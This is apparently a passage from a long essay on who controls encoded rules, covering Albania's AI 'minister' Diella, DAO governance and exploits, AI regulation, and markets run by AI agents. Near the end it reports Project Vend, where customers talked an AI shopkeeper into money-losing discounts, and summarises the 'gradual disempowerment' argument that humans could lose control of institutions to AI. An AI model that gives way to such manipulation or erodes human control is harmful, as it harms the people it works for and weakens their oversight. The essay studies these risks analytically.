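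The legal documents gave Diella far less. Two presidential decrees, of 12 and 15 September, made Rama responsible for setting up and running the virtual minister. DW noted that the decree appointing the 16 cabinet members did not include Diella. It also had no staff or budget of its own, according to ABC Color's *Diella, la "ministra" de IA contra la corrupción, envuelta en un escándalo* (2026). The National Agency for the Information Society (AKSHI) built and runs it with technology from Microsoft and OpenAI, and Anliker, of the Neue Zürcher Zeitung, reports that the agency answers directly to the prime minister. Rama was therefore responsible for what the system would do, and he also supervised the people who would set its parameters and could switch it off.

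Opposition politicians asked whom the police would arrest if the minister made a mistake or helped a fraud, and whether it would be the programmer. El País' *Albania, el laboratorio de Europa en el que la IA combate*, published in February 2026, quotes Rama as saying that the government was delegating only the fast processing of data to Diella, not final decisions. This is a sensible position, but the phrase "manage and award" had suggested that Diella would make those decisions.

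Parliament had already amended the procurement law in 2024 to let AI help draft tenders and monitor contracts, and to let it freeze or unfreeze a tender after a complaint. Brojka (2026), in *AI in Public Procurement in Albania, a Roadmap for Balanced Innovation*, found that the amendments don't specify which institution is liable when a system goes wrong. If one agency ran the software for both drafting and complaints, a bidder who suspected that agency of favouritism would have to complain through the agency's own software. Brojka also warns that a model trained on old tenders could learn to prefer companies that had won through hidden corruption, while its choices appeared neutral.

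Albania's special anti-corruption prosecutors announced on 16 December 2025 that they were investigating manipulated tenders at AKSHI, the agency behind Diella, according to Tirana Times, and its director and deputy director were under house arrest. Prosecutors accuse officials of rigging tenders for a criminal group in return for kickbacks. As of August 2026, the two had been charged but not indicted and the investigation was continuing, according to IntelliNews' *Agency behind Albania's AI minister faces corruption investigation* (2026). No court has ruled on the accusations. Diella's development was not among the suspect tenders, and ABC Color reported in September that nothing suggested anyone had misused the platform itself. The case still bears on Rama's argument that technology has no friends and accepts no coffees, because the people who configure the technology can have personal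 ties.

By then Diella's role in tenders was still mostly a plan. In September 2026 the head of the procurement agency said the project was "still in development" and officials had only just finished drafting its technical specifications. Ministers' dates for its start are hard to reconcile. The Media and Information Agency's *Inteligjenca artificiale në prokurimet publike*, an undated government notice, reports that the economy minister, Delina Ibrahimaj, was aiming for the autumn of the following year. On 7 October 2026 the headline of Abc News' *Fondet do gjurmohen nga tenderi te fiskalizimi* (2026) said she had promised that AI would come into use in procurement "within the autumn".

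On 17 November 2026 the government presented a new centralised purchasing system with Diella as its public face (Kalemi, 2026, *Ministrja Diella prezanton modelin e ri të Prokurimeve të Përqendruara*). In his speech, published in the Media and Information Agency's *Modeli i ri i Prokurimit të Përqendruar, më shumë transparencë*, Rama said that work on the new electronic system was ready to begin. He said Diella was "being prepared" to supervise the drafting of specifications and the evaluation of bids. According to the government's account, humans would still make the decisions. Fourteen months after the promise, Diella was helping citizens obtain documents, and there is no public record that it had awarded a tender.

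### What the Constitutional Court decided

Thirty-nine opposition members of parliament asked the Constitutional Court to strike down the parts of the decrees that concern Diella. The court rejected their request on 8 October 2026 and published its reasons on 9 November. Radio Nacional's *Rrëzimi i kërkesës për shfuqizimin e "Diellës", Kushtetuesja zbardh vendimin* (2026) reports that the judges considered Diella a platform without legal personality, not a minister. The decrees instructed only the prime minister and set no general rule, so the court could not review them in the abstract. The members of parliament also had no standing to argue that the president had intruded on other institutions' powers. Two judges dissented and would have struck the provisions down.

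The court did not approve the appointment, though news headlines could give that impression. ATV's *Propao pokušaj razrješenja albanske AI ministarke* explains that the judges dismissed the case because of the limits of their jurisdiction.

The judges' general remarks may matter more than the result. A technological tool cannot create, extend, transfer or replace a public power, and the official or body that legally holds the power remains responsible for anything done through an AI system, according to 24 Orë's *Zbardhet vendimi për “Diellën”* (2026). The judges also asked for human oversight and for a way to suspend a system if somebody might have manipulated its data. This answers the opposition's question about the programmer, at least in principle, since an official who signs a contract that Diella recommended answers for it. But an official who gets hundreds of recommendations a month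 and lacks the time to check them would be responsible for decisions she hardly made.

### Who controls a DAO?

Unlike Diella, a DAO can let thousands of token holders vote on its rules and parameters, but a few of them usually have most of the votes. In 2022 Chainalysis examined ten large DAOs and found that fewer than 1% of token holders had 90% of the voting power. The exact share is uncertain, because an exchange may hold tokens for thousands of customers at one address and one investor may use many addresses, but no plausible correction would make the votes equal.

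Low turnout concentrates power further. Compound is a lending program whose token holders can vote on everything from thresholds to the use of its funds. In July 2024 a group of investors proposed moving 499,000 of Compound's tokens, worth about $24 million, into a scheme the group had designed. The proposal passed by about 682,000 votes to 634,000. Holders voted only 13% of the 10 million tokens, and less than 7% were enough to win. Other participants called it an attack, and within days the group withdrew the proposal in return for talks about paying token holders a share of Compound's income. The proposal had broken none of the voting rules, but a company's board would probably have had a legal duty to refuse such a transfer even if shareholders had approved it.

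Borrowed votes can make the problem much worse. Beanstalk, a project that issued a dollar-linked token, lost its treasury in April 2022. Its members could pass an urgent proposal by a two-thirds majority one day after its publication. An attacker published a proposal to transfer the treasury, waited, and then, in a single transaction, took out flash loans of about a billion dollars, used them to obtain enough votes, passed the proposal, transferred the treasury and repaid the loans. The project lost about 182 million dollars, of which the attacker kept less than half. The voting program followed its specification, which used the number of tokens a person held at that moment as a proxy for her stake in the project's future. Many DAOs avoid this by counting only the tokens that people held before the proposal appeared, so later loans add no votes.

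Votes don't matter much if somebody else can replace the program. Nobody can edit a smart contract once it is on the blockchain, but developers can give users a contract that merely forwards their instructions to a second one, and keep a key that lets them change which contract that is. Whoever holds this upgrade key can rewrite the rule overnight. In *Not so immutable* (2022), Salehi, Clark and Mannan found 8,225 upgradeable contracts of the types they searched for on Ethereum. About half were each controlled by a single ordinary account, and about 14% needed the signatures of several people. The study counted contracts, not the money in them, and many may have been small or abandoned, so it can't show how much wealth depends on one key. It does show that people often keep control over the rules even where the code is public.

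Some projects disclose who holds their keys and limit how the keys can be used. Arbitrum, a network built on top of Ethereum, has a security council of 12 people elected by token holders. Any nine of them can change its software immediately in an emergency. Because the members are named, users can decide whether they trust at least four to refuse a bad change, which is enough to block it. Voters can also replace the members, although the same few large holders may decide those elections.

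### "The code allowed it"

People who exploit a smart contract often say they only did what the program permitted. If the code is the whole agreement, a payment it makes can't be theft. American courts didn't adopt this principle in 2025, but they didn't make convictions easy either.

The clearest example is the case of Avraham Eisenberg, who borrowed against an inflated token price at Mango Markets. In May 2025 a judge threw out two of his convictions because prosecutors had brought the case in the wrong district. The judge acquitted him of the remaining charge, wire fraud, because prosecutors had not proved that he made a false statement. The platform had no terms of service prohibiting what he did, and it did not tell users that taking a loan meant promising to repay it. Written terms might have changed the outcome. The judge applied the ordinary definition of fraud, which requires deception,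 and did not hold that whatever code permits is lawful.

A second case left the question open. Prosecutors accused two brothers, Anton and James Peraire-Bueno, of taking about 25 million dollars from automated traders by exploiting the software that orders Ethereum transactions. The defence said the brothers had used aggressive trading programs' own tactics against them. In November 2025 the jury could not agree and the judge declared a mistrial, which suggests that ordinary people also find it hard to say when clever trading becomes a crime if the only written rules are in code.

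Courts have treated operators' overrides similarly, by asking what people had agreed to. In 2017 a fault at Quoine, a Singapore exchange, led to trades in ether at about 250 times the market price, and Quoine cancelled them the next day. Singapore's Court of Appeal held in 2020 that this had broken Quoine's contract with the trading firm that profited, because Quoine's own terms made completed trades irreversible. Quoine had not reserved the power to cancel such trades, though many people would think it fair to do so. An operator that invents an override after seeing who has lost could do the same to rescue itself or its friends.

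Handing a program over to a DAO doesn't remove responsibility either. The founders of the trading platform bZx transferred it to the Ooki DAO, partly hoping to put it beyond regulators' reach. In 2023 a federal court in California ordered the DAO to pay a penalty of more than $600,000 and shut down. Nobody had appeared to defend the DAO, so the case was only a weak test of whether a DAO can be held responsible.

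### Rights against an automatic decision

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right does not apply if a contract requires the decision, the person has explicitly consented, or a law authorises it with suitable safeguards. When a company relies on a contract or consent, the person can still contest the decision, give their own view and demand that a human intervene.

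The word "solely" seems easy to get around. A bank can have an employee approve every decision its program makes, or buy a score from another company and treat it as mere advice. The Court of Justice of the European Union closed part of this loophole in December 2023. In that case, a lender had refused a loan to a German applicant after receiving negative information from SCHUFA, Germany's main credit bureau. When the applicant asked SCHUFA to explain the score, it disclosed the score and the general method but kept the weights secret, and argued that the lender had made the decision.

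The court held that calculating the score is an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise the applicant would have had rights only against the lender, which couldn't explain a formula it had never seen, and not against the company that knew it. In terms of the four powers, the judgment gave applicants a right of appeal against whoever sets the parameters. How strongly a lender must rely on the score has to be decided case by case. A lender that rejects almost everyone below 50 points will find it harder to deny strong reliance than one that uses the score alongside an interview.

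In February 2025 the same court ruled on what such a person can learn. A mobile phone company had refused an Austrian customer a 10-euro-a-month contract because she had failed an automated credit check. The court held that she was entitled to an intelligible explanation of how the company had used her data, and that a complex formula would not count as one. Telling her how different data would have changed the result might be enough. If the scoring company claims its method is a trade secret, a court or regulator has to weigh her interest against the company's.

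The EU's AI Act imposes duties that apply before anyone complains. It classes AI systems as high-risk if public authorities use them to decide who gets essential benefits or to reduce or reclaim those benefits, or if anyone uses them to assess a person's creditworthiness, except to detect fraud. Providers of high-risk systems must manage risks, check the quality of their data, document the design and keep logs. They must also design the system so that a supervisor can disregard or reverse its output and stop it safely. An agency that uses such a system must assign its supervision to people with the necessary competence and authority, and must assess the effects on fundamental rights beforehand. People can ask for an explanation of decisions that significantly affect them.

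These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. An amending law that took effect six days earlier postponed them to 2 December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, The National Law Review, 2026). Until the duties apply, a claimant whose benefit an AI system cuts has to rely mainly on Article 22 and national law.

Even after 2027, the Act will not cover many of the programs that have done the most harm. Its definition of AI requires a system to infer how to produce its output, and its preamble excludes software that only carries out rules written entirely by people. A program like Universal Credit's, which subtracts an allowance from earnings and multiplies the rest by a fixed rate, would probably fall outside the definition, as would one that divides annual earnings by 26. Article 22, however, covers any automated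 processing of personal data, however simple.

The Act also exempts some systems within the high-risk categories, such as those that do a narrow procedural task or prepare work for a person to review. Albania will have to adopt these rules to join the EU. Brojka thinks a procurement system would count as high-risk only if it did one of the listed tasks, such as assessing creditworthiness. A program that only ranks bids for public contracts could therefore face lighter duties than one that assesses a person's credit.

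### Why no specification is complete

Better drafting can't make overrides and appeals unnecessary, for reasons that Dylan Hadfield-Menell, a computer scientist, and Gillian Hadfield, a scholar of law and economics, explain in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018). Economists have long known that contracts are incomplete. People can't foresee every circumstance, negotiating about unlikely ones costs money, and a court can't verify some of the things that matter, such as whether an employee was really trying. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield argue that an objective function has the same gaps for the same reasons.

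"Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment" gives the example of a robot that earns a reward for carrying boxes across a room. After its designers have finished, somebody puts a vase in its path. The robot knocks the vase over because its reward depends only on boxes. A human worker whose contract mentions only boxes would walk around the vase, because she knows that her employer would object, a court might side with him, and her colleagues would think badly of her. The law and shared customs in effect add an unwritten clause about vases to her contract.

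Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conclude that designers should stop trying to list everything and should build AI systems that can consult such outside norms, as a person does. This is a research goal, and a fixed benefit formula can't do it. The program that counted two wages in one month had no way to take into account what a reasonable person would think of the result. Institutions outside the program have to correct rules like these.

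Contract theory also explains why it matters who holds the override. When a contract doesn't cover a situation, the party with the remaining control decides what happens. This is why ownership affects how hard the café managers try in Brynjolfsson and Hitzig's model. Similarly, the text of an encoded rule settles only the ordinary cases, and whoever can pause or amend it decides the ones nobody foresaw. A parliament that debates the formula for months but leaves the override to an unnamed official may not realise how much control it has given away.

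But outside norms can be bad or disputed. A clerk who fills a gap according to local custom may treat a foreign applicant worse than the written rule would. Someone has to fill the gaps because rules are incomplete, but that isn't a reason to trust whoever does it.

### Nobody's hand on the switch

One response to untrustworthy officials is to let no one override the rules. The original contracts of Uniswap, the exchange that runs on a formula, work this way. No government or majority of token holders can change them to benefit a friend, and users don't have to wonder what a future manager will do.

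But an unchangeable rule keeps its mistakes and can also fall outside the law's reach. In November 2024 an American appeals court ruled on Treasury sanctions against Tornado Cash, a set of smart contracts that hide where cryptocurrency came from and that North Korean hackers had used. The court held that the unchangeable contracts were nobody's property, since no one could control them or keep others from using them, so the sanctions law did not cover them. The ruling benefited both the users who only wanted privacy and the hackers.

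A rule that people can change only slowly has a milder form of the same problem. In September 2021, Compound's token holders approved an update with a bug that paid some users far too many tokens. About $80 million worth of tokens was at risk at first. The founder said publicly that nobody could switch the payments off, because any change required a vote and a waiting period, which together took seven days. The waiting period was meant to protect users from hasty or hostile changes.

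How long to delay a change to the rules depends on whether slow repairs or hostile changes would do more harm. Suppose a lending program has four urgent faults a year, each of which costs 10,000 euros a day until somebody fixes it, and a 10% chance each year of a hostile change that would cost 2 million euros. Without a delay, nobody notices the hostile change in time. Users catch it 70% of the time with a two-day delay and 90% of the time with a seven-day delay.

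| Delay before any change | Expected cost of faults | Expected cost of hostile changes | Total | Total if a guardian can pause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 200,000 | 200,000 | 200,000 |
| Two days | 80,000 | 60,000 | 140,000 | 68,000 |
| Seven days | 280,000 | 20,000 | 300,000 | 48,000 |

The last column assumes that a guardian can stop the faulty part at once, at a cost of 1,000 euros a day in lost business, but can't change anything. The longer delay is then the better choice. All the figures are invented, but the reasoning applies generally. A pause is urgent and fairly easy to undo, while a change can move money permanently, so it makes sense to let a few people pause a rule quickly but require more people and more time to rewrite it. A guardian could still abuse a pause, for example by stopping withdrawals while her friends sell elsewhere. A delay also protects nobody unless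 somebody reads the proposals, as Beanstalk showed when its attacker waited the required day.

A sunset clause ends a rule or an override on a fixed date unless somebody renews it. It suits emergency powers, because officials find it easier to let an exception continue than to end it. ERCOT's notice during the Texas storm contained something like a sunset, but people didn't follow it. If a program had applied that limit, keeping the price would have required a new and visible order. A sunset is riskier for the basic rule, because a child benefit that lapses while parliament is in recess harms families but not the members who missed the deadline.

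An independent reviewer who can see everyone's payments may find patterns that individual appeals miss, but someone must also be obliged to respond to her findings. The Texas commission was free to decline the correction that the market monitor recommended. A rule could require the commission, within 30 days, either to adopt such a recommendation or to publish its reasons for refusing. The commission would still make the decision, but it would be harder for it to ignore a recommendation without explanation.

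Unlike a reviewer, a court can order the rule's author to change it, as the Court of Appeal in effect did when it found the Universal Credit minister's refusal to do so irrational. But courts are slow. Danielle Johnson made her claim in August 2017 and won her final appeal in 2020, and other people in her position kept losing money in the meantime. It therefore works best to let an official override the rule quickly in an emergency and let a court review that decision afterward.

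Courts also need someone to bring a suitable case. Albania's opposition challenged an instruction to the prime minister, but the instruction set no general rule, and the opposition lacked standing to defend other institutions' powers. A company that lost a contract after Diella evaluated its bid would probably get a hearing more easily, because it could contest a particular decision signed by an official. To prove the evaluation wrong, it would still need the records of what the system recommended and why.

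## What changes if AI agents do most of the buying, selling and managing?

Albania's government says that people will still make the decisions that Diella helps to prepare. But bidders can use AI too, and one day their programs could agree on a contract with the ministry's program before anyone has read it. An AI agent is a program that takes a general instruction, such as "book me a week by the sea", works out the steps and carries them out, including making deals with other agents. Nobody writes an agent's choices in advance, so in an economy of agents the encoded rules are mostly those of the markets where agents trade. These rules determine who may bid, what money they may use, and who pays when a deal goes wrong.

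### Sealed or open, planned or spontaneous

Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Virtual Agent Economies*, use the term "sandbox economy" for a set of linked digital markets in which AI agents trade with one another. In one example, two people's agents want the same holiday accommodation on the same date. One agent gives way, and the other pays it in a virtual currency, which the first agent can later spend on something its own user wants more.

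Tomašev and colleagues, most of whom work at Google DeepMind, sort economies of AI agents by whether somebody planned them and by how easily events inside them affect the human economy.

| | Sealed off from the human economy | Open to it |
|---|---|---|
| **Planned** | A test market where agents trade with play money | A supervised market with its own currency and limits on exchanging it |
| **Spontaneous** | Agents that trade among themselves because dealing with people is awkward | Agents that buy and sell in ordinary markets |

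They expect an agent economy to emerge spontaneously and be open to the human economy unless people act to prevent it, and they worry most about its speed. In the "flash crash" of 2010, automated trading probably worsened a fall that wiped about a trillion dollars off American share prices in 15 minutes. A separate currency for agents could keep a similar crash from reaching people's savings. If an exchange converts only a million euros' worth of that currency a day, officials have time to react to a panic, but people who need their money also have to wait.

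A completely sealed market would be useless, because agents have to buy things that people want. No single company can decide how open the market should be. A hotel gains customers by letting agents book its rooms, so it has a reason to let them even if its owner would prefer that no hotel did.

### An auction with equal budgets

Tomašev and colleagues cite research in which more capable AI assistants negotiated better deals for their users. Agents can negotiate far more often than people, so these advantages could add up quickly. To counter this, they propose an auction based on one imagined by the American legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin, in which everybody starts with the same amount of money. In their version, each user's agent would receive the same number of credits to bid for shared resources, such as computing time or access to data.

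Suppose a city auctions 50 daytime hours and 50 night-time hours on a powerful computer, and Leila and Jonas have 100 credits each. Leila translates for customers who are waiting, so she can use only daytime hours. Jonas runs weather simulations and doesn't mind when they run. At a price of 2 credits an hour, Leila's agent buys all the daytime hours and Jonas's agent buys all the night-time hours.

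If the city had given each of them 25 hours of each kind, Jonas would still have had 50 useful hours, but Leila only 25. The auction also passes Dworkin's envy test, since neither of them would rather have the other's hours. This result depends on the equal budgets. If Leila had started with 20 credits and Jonas with 180, the price would still be 2, but she would get 10 hours and he would get 90.

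Now suppose Leila and Jonas have 100 credits each again, but Leila's cheap agent treats night-time hours as equally useful to her. It might buy 25 hours of each kind, which leaves Jonas with the same bundle. Leila loses half her useful hours, but the auction still passes the envy test because the two bundles are identical.

An agent's skill also matters after the auction. If Leila's agent translates 4 pages an hour and a more expensive one translates 10, the same 50 hours produce 200 pages with hers and 500 with the other. Equal credits give people equal power to bid, but they don't make agents equally good at understanding their users or using what they buy. Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that better agents may bid more effectively, and that the auction leaves out people who have no agent or don't want one.

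The auctioneer also has to count people correctly, because someone who registers ten invented users would receive 1,000 credits. Tomašev and colleagues discuss "proof of personhood" as a defence. One method scans people's irises, and in another, verified people vouch for newcomers. With either method, whoever runs the check decides who gets a budget.

### Markets with a mission

Tomašev and colleagues also propose "mission economies", in which a market rewards agents for working towards a public goal. For example, a government might pay credits for every tonne of plastic that agents get removed from a river. One agent hires boats, another sells it satellite images of the waste, and a third plans the routes. Payment passes back along the chain to each agent that contributed, so officials don't have to decide who does what.

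This arrangement leaves local knowledge dispersed, as Hayek described it, but the government's formula still defines success. An agent earns as much for collecting plastic dumped in the river that morning as for collecting plastic that has been there for years. Tomašev and colleagues warn about this sort of gaming. They also report critics' complaints that missions oversimplify hard problems, favour solutions that officials have already picked, and can damage other goals. Mission-oriented policies have yet to succeed in many areas where they have been proposed. Tomašev and colleagues conjecture that agents may be easier to coordinate than people.

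### Paying for the benefit instead of the service

In the Meaning Alignment Institute's *Market Intermediaries* (2025), Oliver Klingefjord and Joe Edelman propose changing what ordinary sellers get paid for. They argue that most contracts reward something easy to measure, such as hours worked or subscriptions sold, because measuring the actual benefit has cost too much and large suppliers have no reason to negotiate with small customers. They think giving every customer a personal agent wouldn't change this, because Google doesn't want to manage a billion different contracts worth 20 dollars each.

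They therefore propose AI intermediaries that bargain for many customers at once and pay suppliers according to the benefit delivered. Their main example is car repair. With invented numbers, a transaction might go like this:

1. The intermediary interviews drivers and finds 100 who have the same model of car and a worn gearbox. They don't care how the car looks, but they want it to last.
2. It bundles their repairs into one large contract and looks for garages that specialise in such gearboxes.
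3. Each garage names a lowest and a highest price per car. Garage A offers 300 to 700 euros, and garage B offers 450 to 550.
4. The intermediary compares the offers and the garages' past results, and chooses A. The wide range is a sign of confidence, because A earns more than B would only if its work scores above 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1.
5. An advance or an insurance policy lets garage A pay its mechanics while it waits for its money.
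6. A year later, the intermediary checks the cars, interviews the drivers and calculates the score. At 0.9, A receives 300 + 0.9 × 400 = 660 euros per car. At 0.4, it receives 460.

Similar contracts already exist where the benefit is easy to count. Some airlines pay for maintenance according to whether their aircraft can fly on schedule, and some health insurers pay for patients' health rather than for each treatment. Klingefjord and Edelman expect AI to extend such contracts to benefits that only an interview can reveal. *Teaming Up with AI* (2026) considers paying for AI services themselves by results, since a provider that charges by the amount of text has a reason to make its AI wordy. But it warns that evaluating results is noisy and expensive, and that the evaluator is often another AI system.

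The Cosmos Institute objects that the intermediary has to turn "benefit" into criteria, which would hide a great deal of judgement in a system most people never inspect. Klingefjord and Edelman mention that drivers may value learning something about their car. Suppose 95% of garage A's repairs last but it explains nothing, while 85% of garage B's last and it teaches every customer about their car. If the score counts only repairs, A wins by 0.95 to 0.85. If learning makes up a fifth of the score, B wins by 0.88 to 0.76. The intermediary writes the weight given to learning into its rules, but the driver sees only which garage it chose.

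Klingefjord and Edelman want several intermediaries to compete in each market, all of them audited non-profits with transparent methods. The Cosmos Institute doubts that people would be clearly better off choosing between rival theories of their own good than between rival products. This objection seems fairly weak for gearboxes, because a driver whose car breaks down knows that a high score was wrong. It is much stronger for Klingefjord and Edelman's planned pilot, in which an intermediary would learn what 200 people find meaningful in their social lives and direct payments to the organisers of suitable events. Someone who comes home lonely from an event that scored 0.9 may not know whether to doubt the score or herself. Still, companies already steer people by hidden measures such as time spent on an app, and people could at least dispute a published score.

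### What agent markets would need

Auctions and intermediaries both depend on enforceable contracts. In *An Economy of AI Agents*, Hadfield and Koh (2025) point out that human markets rely on institutions so familiar that people forget them. For example, a company has to register before it can sue or be sued in a state's courts, and a credit agency needs to know whose debts it is recording. They found no equivalent institutions for AI agents.

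The simplest approach would be to register each agent to a person or company that is legally responsible for everything it does. But the law seldom holds people responsible for things they could neither foresee nor control. A user who tells an agent to "go make $1 million" has given it hardly any limits. Exempting her from liability would leave victims uncompensated, but holding her responsible for everything the agent does could discourage her from using agents at all.

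Hadfield and Koh's other approach is to treat an agent like a corporation, with legal personhood and assets that a court can seize. If an agent with 10,000 euros causes 200,000 euros of damage, the victims can recover at most a twentieth of their loss. The law would therefore also have to set a minimum for the assets an agent must hold. Otherwise its owner could save money by giving it few assets.

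Records of past behaviour could help an agent decide whom to trust. Tomašev and colleagues suggest digital certificates. For example, a marketplace could sign one to confirm that a seller's agent has completed its sales. Hadfield and Koh warn that more record-keeping isn't always better. If a broken contract stays on an agent's record forever, one accident could exclude it permanently, and buyers may concentrate on a few agents with long histories. If agents can erase or forge their records, cooperation may collapse.

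Governments might also license agents for work such as law or finance, much as they license people. Hadfield and Koh think that judging an advanced AI model requires access to its data and training methods, which companies keep secret, as well as testing the finished model. They pose most of this as questions for economists rather than recommending one set of institutions.

### What the welfare theorems would require

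Economists have a standard argument that markets serve people. The first welfare theorem states that, under certain conditions, competition leads to a result where nobody can become better off without somebody else becoming worse off. Such a result is called efficient, though it can be extremely unequal. The theorem takes for granted that the person who chooses is the person who benefits. Perrier (2026), in *Post-AGI Economies*, asks what happens when an AI agent does the choosing, and restates the theorem with seven conditions:

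- People settle whose welfare counts before trading starts, including whether any AI system's does.
- Everything that affects people's freedom to choose has a price, a fixed assignment or legal protection.
- Each agent chooses what is best for its user, or something such as liability makes it do so.
- Nobody can manipulate other people's beliefs or wants without paying compensation or answering to rules.
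- The quality and origin of goods, and liability for them, are verifiable and reflected in prices or rules.
- Nobody is large enough to influence prices.
- People can always become a little better off by having slightly different goods.

If all seven conditions hold, the market is efficient even when welfare includes people's autonomy. The proof is the classical one applied to a longer list of goods, so the result depends almost entirely on the conditions. A real economy of agents would probably break several of them. An intermediary that bargains for a million customers can move prices, and so can pricing programs that learn not to compete. When a condition fails, the theorem no longer shows that the market is efficient, though it doesn't show that the market is harmful either.

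Perrier also gives a limit on how much a buyer can lose by letting an agent choose for her. If the agent's valuation of every option she can afford is within 5 euros of what that option is worth to her, she loses at most 10 euros. For example, suppose two washing machines have the same price, but one is worth 400 euros to her and the other 391. If the agent values the first at 395 euros and the second at 396, it buys the second and she loses 9 euros. The limit is useful only if somebody can measure how far the agent's valuations differ from hers.

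The second welfare theorem, which concerns fairness, states that a government can reach any efficient result it likes by redistributing wealth and leaving the rest to the market, again under certain conditions. In a companion paper, Perrier argues that this approach can fail when some losses have no price. For example, if no sum of money would make up for losing the right to choose one's own doctor, the government can't take that right away and compensate people in cash, so it has to protect the right directly. If an AI system's welfare counts, a different problem arises when its preferences change with the context or it can rewrite itself, because there may be no stable set of preferences for the market to satisfy. Perrier takes no position on whether any AI system's welfare counts.

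### When agents make the same mistake

AI agents' mistakes distort prices less when they offset each other. If half of a thousand shoppers' agents overrate a brand of shoes and half underrate it by the same amount, total demand and the price are about right, though some shoppers still get the wrong shoes. Hadfield and Koh explain that the price goes wrong when the mistakes are in the same direction, for instance because every agent is a copy of the same model or a third party has manipulated them all. The price then no longer reflects how much people want the shoes, which is the information Hayek valued prices for transmitting.

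*Emergent Alignment via Competition* (2025) makes a more hopeful argument from the same idea. It assumes that no available model shares a user's values exactly, but that some weighted average of the models comes close. For example, one travel agent program might give too much weight to price and another too much to comfort. The paper studies when competition between providers still lets the user do well. But if every program favours the same booking site, no average of them removes that bias, so having many programs doesn't guarantee much variety.

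An AI agent that accurately predicts what a contract will cost may still not leave its user better off. *Accuracy Is Not Welfare* (2026), which tests AI buyers in an artificial market with two sellers, distinguishes accuracy from welfare, which also depends on which contract the buyer chooses and what prices sellers offer. *Artificial Shoppers and Attention Competition* (2026) likewise recommends checking whether consumers still gain after firms adjust their prices. If an agent finds a phone contract worth 5 euros a month more to its user, and sellers respond by charging 4 euros a month more, the user gains only 1 euro a month.

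Prices can also fall. Hadfield and Koh describe a model in which agents that distort their users' preferences lower prices so much that consumers gain overall. In a model by the economist Annie Liang, imperfect AI "clones" search for partners on people's behalf. When compatibility depends on enough traits, a person does better by meeting two people herself than by having her clone search an unlimited number of other clones.

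### Shops and markets run by agents

The experiments with real agents are much narrower in scope than these theories. Hadfield and Koh cite tests in which language models bargained with one another and some got far better deals than others. They also cite a study in which models cooperated in a repeated prisoner's dilemma but did badly at a game where two players want to meet and prefer different places. Trade requires both skills, since a buyer and a seller often want a deal but disagree on the terms.

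In 2025, Microsoft researchers built a simulated market called Magentic Marketplace, where customers' agents looked for services such as restaurant meals and businesses' agents replied with offers. The customers' agents tended to accept the first reasonable offer, so a business could gain more by replying quickly than by offering something better. This casts doubt on the hope that agents will make markets more competitive by comparing every offer. But a market's designers can reduce the advantage of replying first, for example by holding back all offers until a deadline.

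In Project Vend, Anthropic had an AI model run a shop, which lost money. Customers talked the model into discounts, and it sold metal cubes for less than it had paid. Anthropic later tried again with newer models and better tools, and the shop mostly stopped losing money, although staff could still talk the models into bad ideas. The improvement is a good reason not to treat the early mistakes as permanent.

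A small shop whose customers worked for the company that built the model is weak evidence about how an agent would run a factory. The simulated market also lacked owners with money at stake, who in a real market would spend months redesigning their products and prices to suit the agents. So these experiments reveal weaknesses that a market's rules need to allow for, but they can't show whether an economy of agents would make people richer or poorer.

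### If institutions no longer need people

Kulveit and colleagues (2025) give the most far-reaching warning in *Gradual Disempowerment*. They argue that if AI agents become good at their work, humanity could lose control of its future even without any AI system plotting to take it.

Kulveit and colleagues' central premise is that machines will become more competitive than people in almost every role, including work, decision-making, art and companionship. They also assume that economies and states have served people partly because they needed people's labour and consent, and that competition pushes institutions to replace people even if their leaders would rather not. They quote an earlier scenario by Critch and Russell in which companies prefer to deal with fully automated companies because the deals go through faster, so a firm that keeps its human buyers loses business to firms that have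 automated theirs.

Suppose a state raises 80 of every 100 euros of its revenue from taxes on wages and on what workers buy with them. If most workers go on strike, the government soon runs short of money, so it has a strong reason to listen to them. If AI companies later provide 95 of every 100 euros, the same strike costs the government at most 5. Citizens can still vote, but they have lost a way of making the government respect the vote. BlueDot's summary of the argument describes a scenario in which elections continue every five years, but governments can no longer change the systems they depend on.

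One reply is that people can keep their influence without working. Pensioners produce little that anyone pays for, but they vote, own property and are often politically powerful. If everyone owned shares in the AI companies, most people might be richer than they are now. However, a share is worth only what courts will enforce, and pensioners live in states that still depend on younger people's work. Many governments that live on oil revenue pay little attention to their citizens, but Norway was a stable democracy before it found oil and has remained one. This suggests that protections are easier to build while governments still need people.

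Another reply is that loyal AI agents would warn their users and help them resist. This would help with dangers that come from ignorance, but less with competition, because an agent could correctly advise a factory owner that she will go bankrupt unless she replaces her staff. Even if every owner got equally good advice, the result could be one that none of them wanted. No owner could prevent this alone, just as no single hotel can keep agents out of the travel market. The owners would need a law or an agreement that binds them all, and agents might make such agreements easier to negotiate.

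*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) questions the assumption in gradual scenarios that AI will keep improving without interruption. Some of these scenarios also predict that AI will weaken economies and political systems. A society in crisis might not be able to keep building better AI, though a halt caused by a crisis would hardly be reassuring.

Other responses accept much of the argument. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* agrees that cultures have so far had to keep people economically productive, and that this constraint would disappear if AI made human labour obsolete. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, knows of no good solution and thinks all the known options seem horrible. The premise about competition is plausible, since firms already replace workers whose colleagues would like to keep them. The premise that machines will outdo people at almost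 everything is much less certain, and the conclusion depends on it.

Roger Myerson, one of the founders of mechanism design, raises a related worry from a weaker assumption in *An Economic Perspective on the Potential Challenges of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). He starts from the pandemic, when some people, whom he calls networkers, could work from home, while others, whom he calls caretakers, had to be physically present. Networkers receive information through a computer, apply what they know and send out new information. With enough records of how experts do this, developers can in principle train AI to do it too.

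Motors replaced muscles, while electric communication made human judgement more useful over long distances. In the 20th century, far more people worked with information in large organisations, and Myerson thinks this literate middle class may have helped democracy to spread. If AI instead replaces these people, a few directors could run much larger companies and government departments. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig also expect AI to favour central control, but Myerson is concerned with the political effects.

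He proposes considering a tax on AI to pay for human education, since workers and firms will have less reason to invest in human skills. He also wants to strengthen the local foundations of political institutions. His argument doesn't require human labour to become worthless. Nurses and electricians would still have work, and their strikes would still cause disruption. But a government whose analysts and administrators were mostly programs could carry out a policy that human staff would once have refused to administer.
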